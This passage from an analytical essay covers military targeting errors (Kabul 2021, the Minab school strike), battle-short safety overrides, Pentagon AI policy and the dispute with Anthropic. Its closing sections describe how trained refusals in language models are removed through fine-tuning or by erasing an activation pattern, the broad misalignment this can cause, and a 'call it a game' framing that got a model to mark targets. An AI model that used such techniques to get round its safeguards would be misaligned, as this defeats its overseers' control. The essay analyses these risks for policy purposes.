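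A strike on the wrong target can also go unrecorded as an error if the army counts the dead as combatants. The same newspaper reported in 2012, citing officials, that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved their innocence. Few people would be looking for that intelligence after the strike.

Assessors also tend to start from the intelligence that led to the strike. Suppose an informant wrongly says that militants meet in a house. An analyst who later sees the bodies of six men in the ruins may take them as proof that the informant was right, although a strike on a family gathering would have left the same evidence.

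### Wrong payments and car crashes

A bank customer who notices a payment she didn't make will probably complain that day. Banks also compare their records with one another, so they can find a missing sum even if nobody complains. When a driverless car hits someone, there are usually witnesses, camera recordings and a police report, and US rules require the company to report the crash.

These checks can work even when a company is not open about what happened. After a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a woman in October 2023, the company did not at first tell California's vehicle regulator about the dragging. The regulator learned of it within two weeks and suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The victim of a mistaken air strike, by contrast, may be dead, or may live under a hostile government and have no way to contact the air force responsible.

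Civilian errors can still go uncorrected for years. From 1999, faulty accounting software called Horizon showed false shortfalls at British post offices. Many of the people who ran them complained, but the Post Office trusted the computer, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. A High Court judge did not rule until 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Quick complaints help only if the organisation receiving them is willing to doubt its own system. The difference between civilian and military systems depends on institutions as much as on technology.

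### What 100 clean investigations show

Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, fully investigates 100 chosen at random and finds that none hit a wrong target. It can't conclude from this that the error rate is close to zero, because a sample of this size can easily miss a small number of errors.

If e is the share of all strikes that hit a wrong target, then

chance of finding no errors in 100 investigations = (1 − e)^100

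At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result is about 37%, so one would not be surprising. At 3%, the chance is 0.97^100, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 3% is roughly the highest error rate that fits the result, so the 1,000 strikes could include anywhere from zero to about 30 errors. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n clean results, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

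This assumes that a full investigation always recognises a wrong target. If investigators rely on the original intelligence and recognise only half of the wrong targets, the limit doubles to about 6%, or 60 strikes.

Investigations usually begin with a complaint, a news report or an unusually large number of deaths, so the strikes investigated are not a random sample. Suppose 40 of an air force's 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, but the air force receives complaints about only 20 strikes, all in towns that journalists can visit. Investigators confirm that ten of the 20 were mistakes. A critic could say that half of the investigated strikes were mistakes, and the air force could say that it has confirmed errors in only 1% of its strikes. Both statements would be true, but the actual error rate is 4%.

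### Khan and Gopal's count in northern Iraq

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal avoided some of this bias by visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017), published in the New York Times Magazine. Their systematic sample covered 103 strikes in three areas that Islamic State had held. They went door to door, interviewed survivors and officials, and compared what they heard with satellite images and the coalition's information.

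"The Uncounted," a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation, found that about one in five of the coalition strikes it identified in Iraq had killed civilians. The coalition had at the time acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes there, or about one in 157, so the rate the investigation found was about 31 times the official one.

The one-in-five figure comes from 103 strikes, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 29%. All three areas sampled were inhabited, and strikes on desert roads or isolated bunkers probably kill fewer civilians, so the factor of 31 may be too high for Iraq as a whole. But even a national rate one quarter of what Khan and Gopal found would be nearly eight times the coalition's.

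A bomb that hits a real militant can also kill his neighbours, so a civilian death does not prove that the target was wrong. In about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby, though some of these strikes may have been aimed at fighters who had since left without trace. The study is strong evidence that an air force can badly undercount the harm it does, but it offers little evidence about AI, which was not known to have chosen any of these targets.

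### The Kabul drone strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, US drone operators followed a Toyota for about eight hours. They believed the driver worked with Islamic State and was carrying explosives. A missile then killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Officials pointed to a second explosion as evidence that the car had held a bomb, and three days after the strike the top American general called it "righteous". New York Times reporters visited the house, spoke to Ahmadi's colleagues and found footage of him loading containers of water. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the Pentagon admitted it was a mistake. Its investigators thought the second explosion had probably come from a propane tank.

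The analysts had up-to-date information, since they had watched the car on live video for hours. An Air Force review attributed the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. After the strike, the same belief made a burning gas tank look like proof that the target had been the right one.

Documents that the New York Times later obtained showed that military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and concluded within three hours that it had killed at least three children. Much of the 19-day delay therefore came from working out who Ahmadi was and telling the public. The delay might have been far longer if the missile had hit a remote valley instead of a capital city full of journalists.

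### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not released that investigation, so outsiders cannot check which findings the officials chose to share or how they interpreted them.

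The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school was still less than 100 yards from the base. By 2017 it had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

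In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the main database the military draws targets from, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

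The preparation for the war left little time to find the mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Maven system had cut much of that work to several minutes. Someone entered the school's site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

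Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally examine a target before a strike. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. If all the reviewers started from the same wrong entry, another reviewer would have helped only by consulting a different source.

Two checks might have raised doubts about the target. One was target vetting, an optional process in which specialists test the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The other was review by a civilian-protection team. The Pentagon expanded these teams after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the headcount of several by about 90%. US Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. Such a team might have mapped the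 civilian buildings around the base, though officials could not say whether this would have raised doubts in time.

#### Maven's role

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

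Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism could both be correct. Software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on it for something it doesn't do. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users' ideas of what such tools do often differ from the contract.

The published accounts do not show that AI chose the school. It was in the target database, with the wrong label, years before Maven became central to American operations. Maven may have moved it up the list for the first day, or people may have done so independently. The strike is therefore weak evidence about how often AI selects wrong targets, but better evidence about what can happen when software speeds up the use of old data and leaves people less time to check it.

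#### The UN mission's finding and the death toll

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The mission said the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target was reckless, which is more serious than negligent. Its finding is not a court judgment. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission as saying that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

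The press accounts of the Pentagon investigation instead emphasise the outdated database entry. Both explanations could be true, because a report about a commander would have seemed more believable if the building was listed as a military facility. But if the report was the main reason for the strike, correcting the database might not have prevented it. The unreleased investigation could help settle whether it was the main reason.

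Death tolls also differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Livingstone gives at least 168, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Iranian claims ran as high as 180 and that the US government had confirmed none of them as of March. The lowest count is more than 15 times the toll in Kabul.

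### Years before the strike and hours after it

The mistake about Minab went uncorrected for years, but some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible. The table shows these two periods separately and compares them with those for Kabul.

| Strike | How long the error existed beforehand | When people in the military reportedly knew | When the government admitted it |
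|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | About eight hours of surveillance | Within three hours, that children were dead | After 19 days |
| Minab, 28 February 2026 | About nine years after the building work; almost seven after the analyst's note | Within hours, that the US was responsible | Not by late September 2026 |

Better methods of assessing strikes would have made little difference at Minab, because one strike on the school was enough to do the harm. The error needed to be found before then, between 2017 and February 2026. Every review also missed the wrong location that, by the American account, led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

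Discovering an error soon after a strike mainly helps prevent similar errors with other targets on the same list. At a rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, about 250 would already have taken place if officers had learned of the mistake after six hours and immediately stopped to recheck everything. If 2% of the database entries were equally out of date, about five of those strikes would have hit wrong targets.

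The long silence after the strike was mostly a failure to disclose. Within a week, two officials had told Reuters that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, and in July members of Congress demanded its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day, President Donald Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials later said the investigation had been almost complete for several months.

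An army may still be able to correct its own systems under this kind of secrecy, but outsiders can't check whether the correction works, and other armies can't learn about a weakness they may share.

Minab is also unusual because so many people could see that something had gone wrong. The school operated openly, the victims were mostly children, and pictures of the ruins soon circulated abroad. A strike on a disused warehouse that killed two night watchmen might never have prompted an inquiry. Errors that become public quickly are therefore a poor guide to how long others remain hidden.

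The facts can remain in dispute even for strikes that attract attention. The UN mission also attributed to the United States an attack that day on a sports centre in the Iranian city of Lamerd, and said the attack had killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into the city that day. If its officers believe this, they have no reason to look for an error in their own targeting.

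### Ten Pentagon AI projects

An army can also look for errors by monitoring its software continuously after deployment. For example, it can check a target-recognition program's answers against later evidence and watch whether accuracy falls in a new region or season. On 14 October 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, which included software to identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

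Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks of using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring.

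A project whose official answered "don't know" may still have a monitoring plan, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The GAO selected these ten projects from more than 300, so the results don't show that 30% of the Pentagon's AI projects lack a monitoring plan. Still, a plan that the responsible official has not heard of is unlikely to help detect many errors. Monitoring is also easier to add early, while engineers are deciding what data the system will store.

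Few people are available to help these teams. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. A council that was supposed to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they had during that period.

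The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a formal charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, which is too soon to judge. However, officials had already told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

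### Digital records and automatic re-checks

Software could also help people find errors sooner. A planner may forget why he considered a building suspicious, but a digital system can store the images he used, their dates, every change to the entry and the name of each person who approved it. After finding one mistake, investigators could search for every other target that relied on the same source, which could take weeks on paper for 1,000 targets.

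Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. The person said the function had already caught some anomalies. There are no published figures on how many it missed or how many sound targets it questioned. The Decoder describes a separate proposal to compare military targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

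An invented example shows why an automatic check could help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are no longer military, and the check flags 80% of these and 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 58 targets, including eight of the 10 that are no longer military. Reviewers with 20 hours could spend about 20 minutes on each flagged target, compared with 72 seconds each if they had to examine all 1,000. However, the check would miss two targets that are no longer military, and reviewers might examine these even less carefully because the software had not flagged them. The tendency to defer to a machine's advice could cancel part of the benefit.

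The check must also use information independent of the original entry. A program that searched only the main target database would have found the Minab school labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The analyst's 2019 note was already digital, but it was in a different system. The school also had its own website, and Reuters reporters consulted an archived copy within days of the strike. A program with access to either source might have flagged the building in seconds.

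An opponent could exploit such a program by listing a barracks as a school on public maps. This would work if every flagged target were automatically removed from the target list, so a person would still have to check the map against recent images, which in Minab would have shown a playground.

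## Safeguards switched off in wartime

Checking a target takes time that an army at war may decide it can't spare. Engineers faced the same problem with military machinery long before AI, and built a switch to turn off the safeguards.

### The battle short switch

Most electrical equipment shuts itself down when it overheats or a part fails. This protects the equipment, but it can leave a warship without radar during an attack. A battle short is a switch that bypasses these automatic cut-outs, so the equipment runs until someone turns it off or it breaks. The name comes from bridging, or shorting, fuses before combat, sometimes with a copper bar in the fuse holder.

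The switch bypasses different protections on different machines. It disables the overheating protection on the Navy computers described in the training text *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, and a horn on some models warns the crew. On a 200-kilowatt Army generator, it overrides every protective device except the emergency stop and those for excessive speed and short circuits, according to the manual *TM 9-6115-730-10*. *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* covers a generator that powers a radar, probably the Patriot's, judging by the manual's abbreviations. In battle short, that generator keeps running despite faults in oil pressure, temperature or voltage, but still stops if it is overloaded.

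Who decides also varies. A soldier can lift a cover on the 200-kilowatt generator and flip the switch. The control station normally turns on battle short for the radar's generator automatically during certain phases of operation, and soldiers may turn it on by hand only for short periods. On Navy ships, the commanding officer decides whether to keep faulty machinery running when this risks permanent damage, according to the training text *Engineering Casualty Control*.

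The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007), a non-binding handbook, recommends a warning light and a warning sound on any equipment with a battle short. It also advises designers not to let the battle short bypass "catastrophic fault interlocks". The handbook is stricter about the bypasses that technicians use during repairs, recommending that the interlock be restored automatically when the equipment's door is closed. Its paragraph on battle short doesn't recommend an automatic reset, a time limit or a log.

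An override can endanger people as well as equipment. The U.S. Army's *TM 9-6115-639-13*, another generator manual, warns that prolonged use of the override could expose personnel to electric shock. An override can also cause the power loss it is meant to prevent. During a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942, the American battleship South Dakota lost power to its radar, radios and most of its guns, reportedly after its chief engineer had locked down a circuit breaker. Japanese ships then hit it about two dozen times.

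### When an override makes sense

Suppose that a warship's radar is overheating. If the crew lets it shut down, it will be off for ten minutes. If they override the cut-out, there is a 30% chance of ruining the radar, which would cost $5 million to replace. Losing the ship would cost $1 billion. Overriding is then the better choice if

a × L > d × D

where a is the extra chance of losing the ship while the radar is off, L is the cost of the ship, d is the chance of ruining the radar and D is the cost of replacing it.

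| Situation | Extra chance of losing the ship | Expected loss from shutting down | Expected loss from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles on their way | 8% | $80 million | $1.5 million |
| Patrol during a crisis | 0.1% | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Peacetime exercise | 1 in 10 million | $100 | $1.5 million |

With these invented numbers, overriding is worthwhile only if a shutdown would add more than 0.15% to the chance of losing the ship. Under fire, the crew should clearly override. Even if the radar fails at once in the 30% of cases where the override ruins it, keeping it on in the other 70% saves an expected $56 million. In the crisis, the crew should let the radar shut down because the added danger is only 0.1%, but a nervous captain could easily mistake that for 1%. A crew that forgets to turn the override off after the battle keeps risking the radar for no benefit.

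The crew mostly risks its own ship and equipment, but when an army relaxes a rule about whom it may attack, much of the added risk falls on other people. Sullivan argues that this is a basic difference between military and civilian AI. A company that deploys a bad tool faces lawsuits and loses customers, while civilians near the battlefield suffer the worst errors of a military tool. A commander who gives those civilians' deaths no weight will think almost any override is worthwhile.

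### Israel's orders of October 2023

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, against whom and with whose approval soldiers may use force. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel had changed its rules on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack that killed about 1,200 people. Its reporters had reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

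According to the newspaper, an order issued at 1 p.m. that day let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on ordinary fighters even if up to 20 civilians were at risk. In earlier conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five, and rarely ten or more. On 8 October the high command limited the total number of civilians put at risk to 500 a day, but it dropped this limit two days later.

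The magazine +972 had reported similar figures in April 2024. Its sources said officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant marked by the Lavender system, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military told the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had consistently followed the law. It had earlier said in response to the Lavender reports that it assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

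The daily limit mattered because AI tools had greatly increased the number of targets. Sullivan reports that Israel went from identifying 50 a year in Gaza to 100 a day. If officers had attacked 100 targets a day and risked 20 civilians each time, they would have endangered 2,000 people a day. That figure is a ceiling, not an estimate of deaths, because not every strike reached the maximum. A daily limit of 500 would have stopped them after 25 such strikes. Sullivan points out that international law judges whether civilian harm is excessive for each strike separately, not for all strikes combined. No other rule limited the total once Israel removed its own daily limit.

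The army tightened some rules again in November 2023. The New York Times reported that it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, but that the rules stayed much looser than before the war.

### Nuclear authority delegated in advance

A government can also write its wartime override years before any war. In the 1950s, American planners feared that a Soviet attack might kill the president or cut him off from his forces. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. Under the declassified documents, which the National Security Archive began to publish in 1998, senior commanders could retaliate if there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor.

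Eisenhower worried that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish, according to notes of a 1958 meeting. In January 1961 the new national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in 1964. That September, after his election opponent had raised the subject, Johnson said publicly that only the president could release nuclear weapons.

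In October 1968 Johnson's advisers reviewed the instructions with him. They found that if the president was dead or missing, the plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack had been conventional or accidental. Johnson changed the plan so that commanders could respond against just one of the countries and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

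No commander ever used the authority. Its purpose was reasonable, since an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing one man would have a reason to try. But the authority had become broader than that purpose required, and it went largely uncorrected for nine years because few people knew about it and those who did had no deadline for reviewing it.

### The waiver in the American directive on autonomous weapons

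The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review. The directive's other requirements still apply after a waiver, including the rule on time and area, but fewer senior people check whether the weapon meets them.

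There is a good case for such a waiver. If an enemy began using a new kind of drone swarm, a review lasting several months could lead to more deaths than a hastily approved defence would. The waiver's weakness is that the directive does not define "urgent", so a department preparing for war could apply the word to almost anything. Congress added a partial check in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which requires annual reports until the end of 2029 listing the autonomous weapons that officials have approved and those that received a waiver. No use of the waiver appears to be publicly known.

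### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name for itself. In the strategy, Hegseth writes that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

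In AI safety, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its operators intend, and most commentators have read the sentence that way. The memorandum does not define the word, so Hegseth may have meant agreement among the department's offices. The instructions around it are clearer. Staff should weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and the blockers Hegseth wants eliminated include rules on testing and certification. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release.

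Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it too. Hegseth also ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. It is unclear whether either power covers the rules on autonomous weapons.

The strategy's override calculation uses the numbers for a ship under fire, though the department was then at peace. Hegseth's reason is that the United States could lose the race to adopt AI. That may be true, but the danger of falling behind builds up over months or years, whereas a missile arrives in minutes. Delaying a model by two weeks to test it therefore does much less harm in the AI race than on a ship under fire.

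Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the means to test what it now adopts quickly. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently tests weapons by about half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The latest public accuracy figures for the Maven targeting system date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee for AI, but the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three by August 2026.

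Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that also criticizes the Pentagon's approach, reports the same sharp cuts to weapons testing and the assessment of civilian harm.

The strategy has changed practice less than its language suggests. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying software as secure enough for a military network can still take 12 to 18 months, and that no Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported a time below six months. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. The old safeguards therefore survive partly because the bureaucracy is slow. This is poor protection, because the delay comes from network security checks, which do not show whether a model can tell a school from a barracks.

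### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. This conflicted with the terms set by Anthropic, one of four companies awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each in mid-2025. Anthropic insisted on keeping the right to limit the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Less than 24 hours later, US forces reportedly used Claude in the opening attack on Iran.

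Anthropic's limits were a safeguard controlled by the supplier, which is unusual for weapons. A company that sells a missile does not normally choose its targets. The government argues that elected officials, bound by law, should decide how to use a legal product. Kane and Chaudhry accept that leaving such decisions to private companies is a problem, but say the government's argument would be stronger if the Pentagon could verify for itself what the models do.

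On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised to work on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers makes the department less dependent on any single model, which reduces the risk that one flaw will make many systems fail at once. It also makes one company's limits on use easier to get around if the other seven will do the work.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, kept the 30-day target and also ordered the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. The memorandum made assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four main aims. But Kane and Chaudhry found that it gave no office responsibility for this work and directed no money to it. The Pentagon now has a reason to prefer suppliers that set fewer limits, and it has little ability to replace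 those limits with its own tests.

### Wartime rules that became stricter

Armies sometimes tighten their rules during a war. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, allowed air strikes on houses only under a few narrow conditions. The United Nations counted 596 civilian deaths caused by Afghan government and international forces that year, 28% fewer than the 828 in 2008. The order covered only half of 2009, so it cannot explain the whole drop. Some soldiers complained that it put them in greater danger.

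McChrystal's reasons were partly military. He believed killing civilians created more enemies than it removed. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) later estimated that an incident in which NATO forces killed two civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks in an average district over the next six weeks. An army fighting such a war therefore has a military reason to protect civilians. The Israeli orders were a response to a sudden attack, whereas McChrystal was trying to win over a population after nearly eight years of fighting. Whether an army relaxes its rules seems to depend on what its leaders think they need to do to win.

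The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also led to calls for tighter control. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have a larger role, but this required new software, displays and training, and the board reported long after the invasion was over. Tightening a rule can take much longer than relaxing one, because it may require equipment that does not yet exist, while an army can relax a rule in an afternoon with one order.

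Civilians bypass safety systems as well. NASA's tracking stations used battle short switches on their computers during critical moments of the Apollo flights. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant blocked several automatic shutdown signals to finish a test, although later investigators blamed the reactor's design more. In American hospitals, Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied barcode scanners that check each drug against the patient's records, and found that nurses had overridden alerts for about 10% of the medications they recorded, often for practical reasons such as a damaged barcode. Pressure to get work done is enough to make people switch off safeguards even without an enemy, and war makes the consequences of stopping much worse.

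### Records, time limits and reversal

The hospital researchers could count overrides because the scanners had recorded them. Most of the military cases left a poorer record.

| Override | Who could see it | Time limit | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle short | The crew, through a light and a sound where designers follow the guidance | "Short periods" for manual use on one generator | The crew turns it off; the 200-kilowatt generator will not start with it on |
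| Israel's orders of October 2023 | The army, until journalists obtained them | None reported | Partly tightened after about a month |
| Advance nuclear authority | A small circle of officials and commanders | None known | Narrowed in 1968 |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | The Pentagon, with an annual list for Congress | None in the directive | No known case |
| Waivers under the 2026 AI strategy | The Barrier Removal Board | None in the strategy | Still in force in August 2026 |

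The generator that will not start in battle short has the best design of the five because nobody has to remember to restore its protection. A waiver of a safeguard can work the same way if it expires unless a named official renews it. For example, a waiver for an untested targeting model might last 30 days and end if nobody has tested the model by then. Commanders could object that a safeguard might return in the middle of a battle, so the official would need to be able to renew the waiver quickly.

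Kane and Chaudhry's main proposal also resembles the handbook's advice on catastrophic faults. They would allow AI models onto military networks with provisional security approval, but would never waive the separate test of whether a model does what its supplier claims. An officer in combat then wouldn't have to work out which checks nobody may bypass, because that would have been decided in peacetime.

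### Overriding a trained model

A battle short disables a fixed set of protections, which an engineer can look up. The restrictions on a language model are harder to list because they take several forms. Some are contract terms, and some are separate programs that filter requests and answers. An army or its supplier can turn these off, record the change and turn them on again. Others come from training, which adjusts the billions of numbers that produce all the model's behaviour so that it refuses certain requests.

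Militaries have reasons to want an override. In the Vals AI tests, OpenAI's models mostly refused to mark targets or returned empty lists, and an officer could take an empty list to mean there were no targets. Suppliers already adjust for this. Anthropic said in June 2025 that the versions of Claude it had built for national security agencies refused less often when working with classified material.

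Removing trained refusals is also easy. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid most of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in 13 openly available models, refusal depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing and kept most of their other abilities.

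It is much harder to know what else has changed. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whereas the original model almost never did. This wider change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. An army that retrained a model for targeting might therefore avoid such side effects by making the legitimate purpose clear in the training examples. But nobody has published a test of this on a military model, and the army would have to check the model's behavior well outside targeting to find any side effects.

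If the supplier has kept the original model, the army can easily restore the restriction by loading that model again. It is harder to tell which version is running, because nothing marks a retrained model as altered and its reports look like those of the original. Copies may remain on drones and laptops after the army orders them withdrawn, and staff used to a model that never refuses may be reluctant to give it up.

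Users can also override a model without anyone's permission. In the Vals tests, GPT-6 Astra marked targets far more often when the researchers called the task a game. A soldier in a hurry could discover a phrase like that and pass it on to his unit. The phrase would look like any other text in a request, so it would not be recorded as an override unless somebody had thought to search for it. Limits outside the model would still hold, such as a rule in separate software that no target goes forward without a second person's code.
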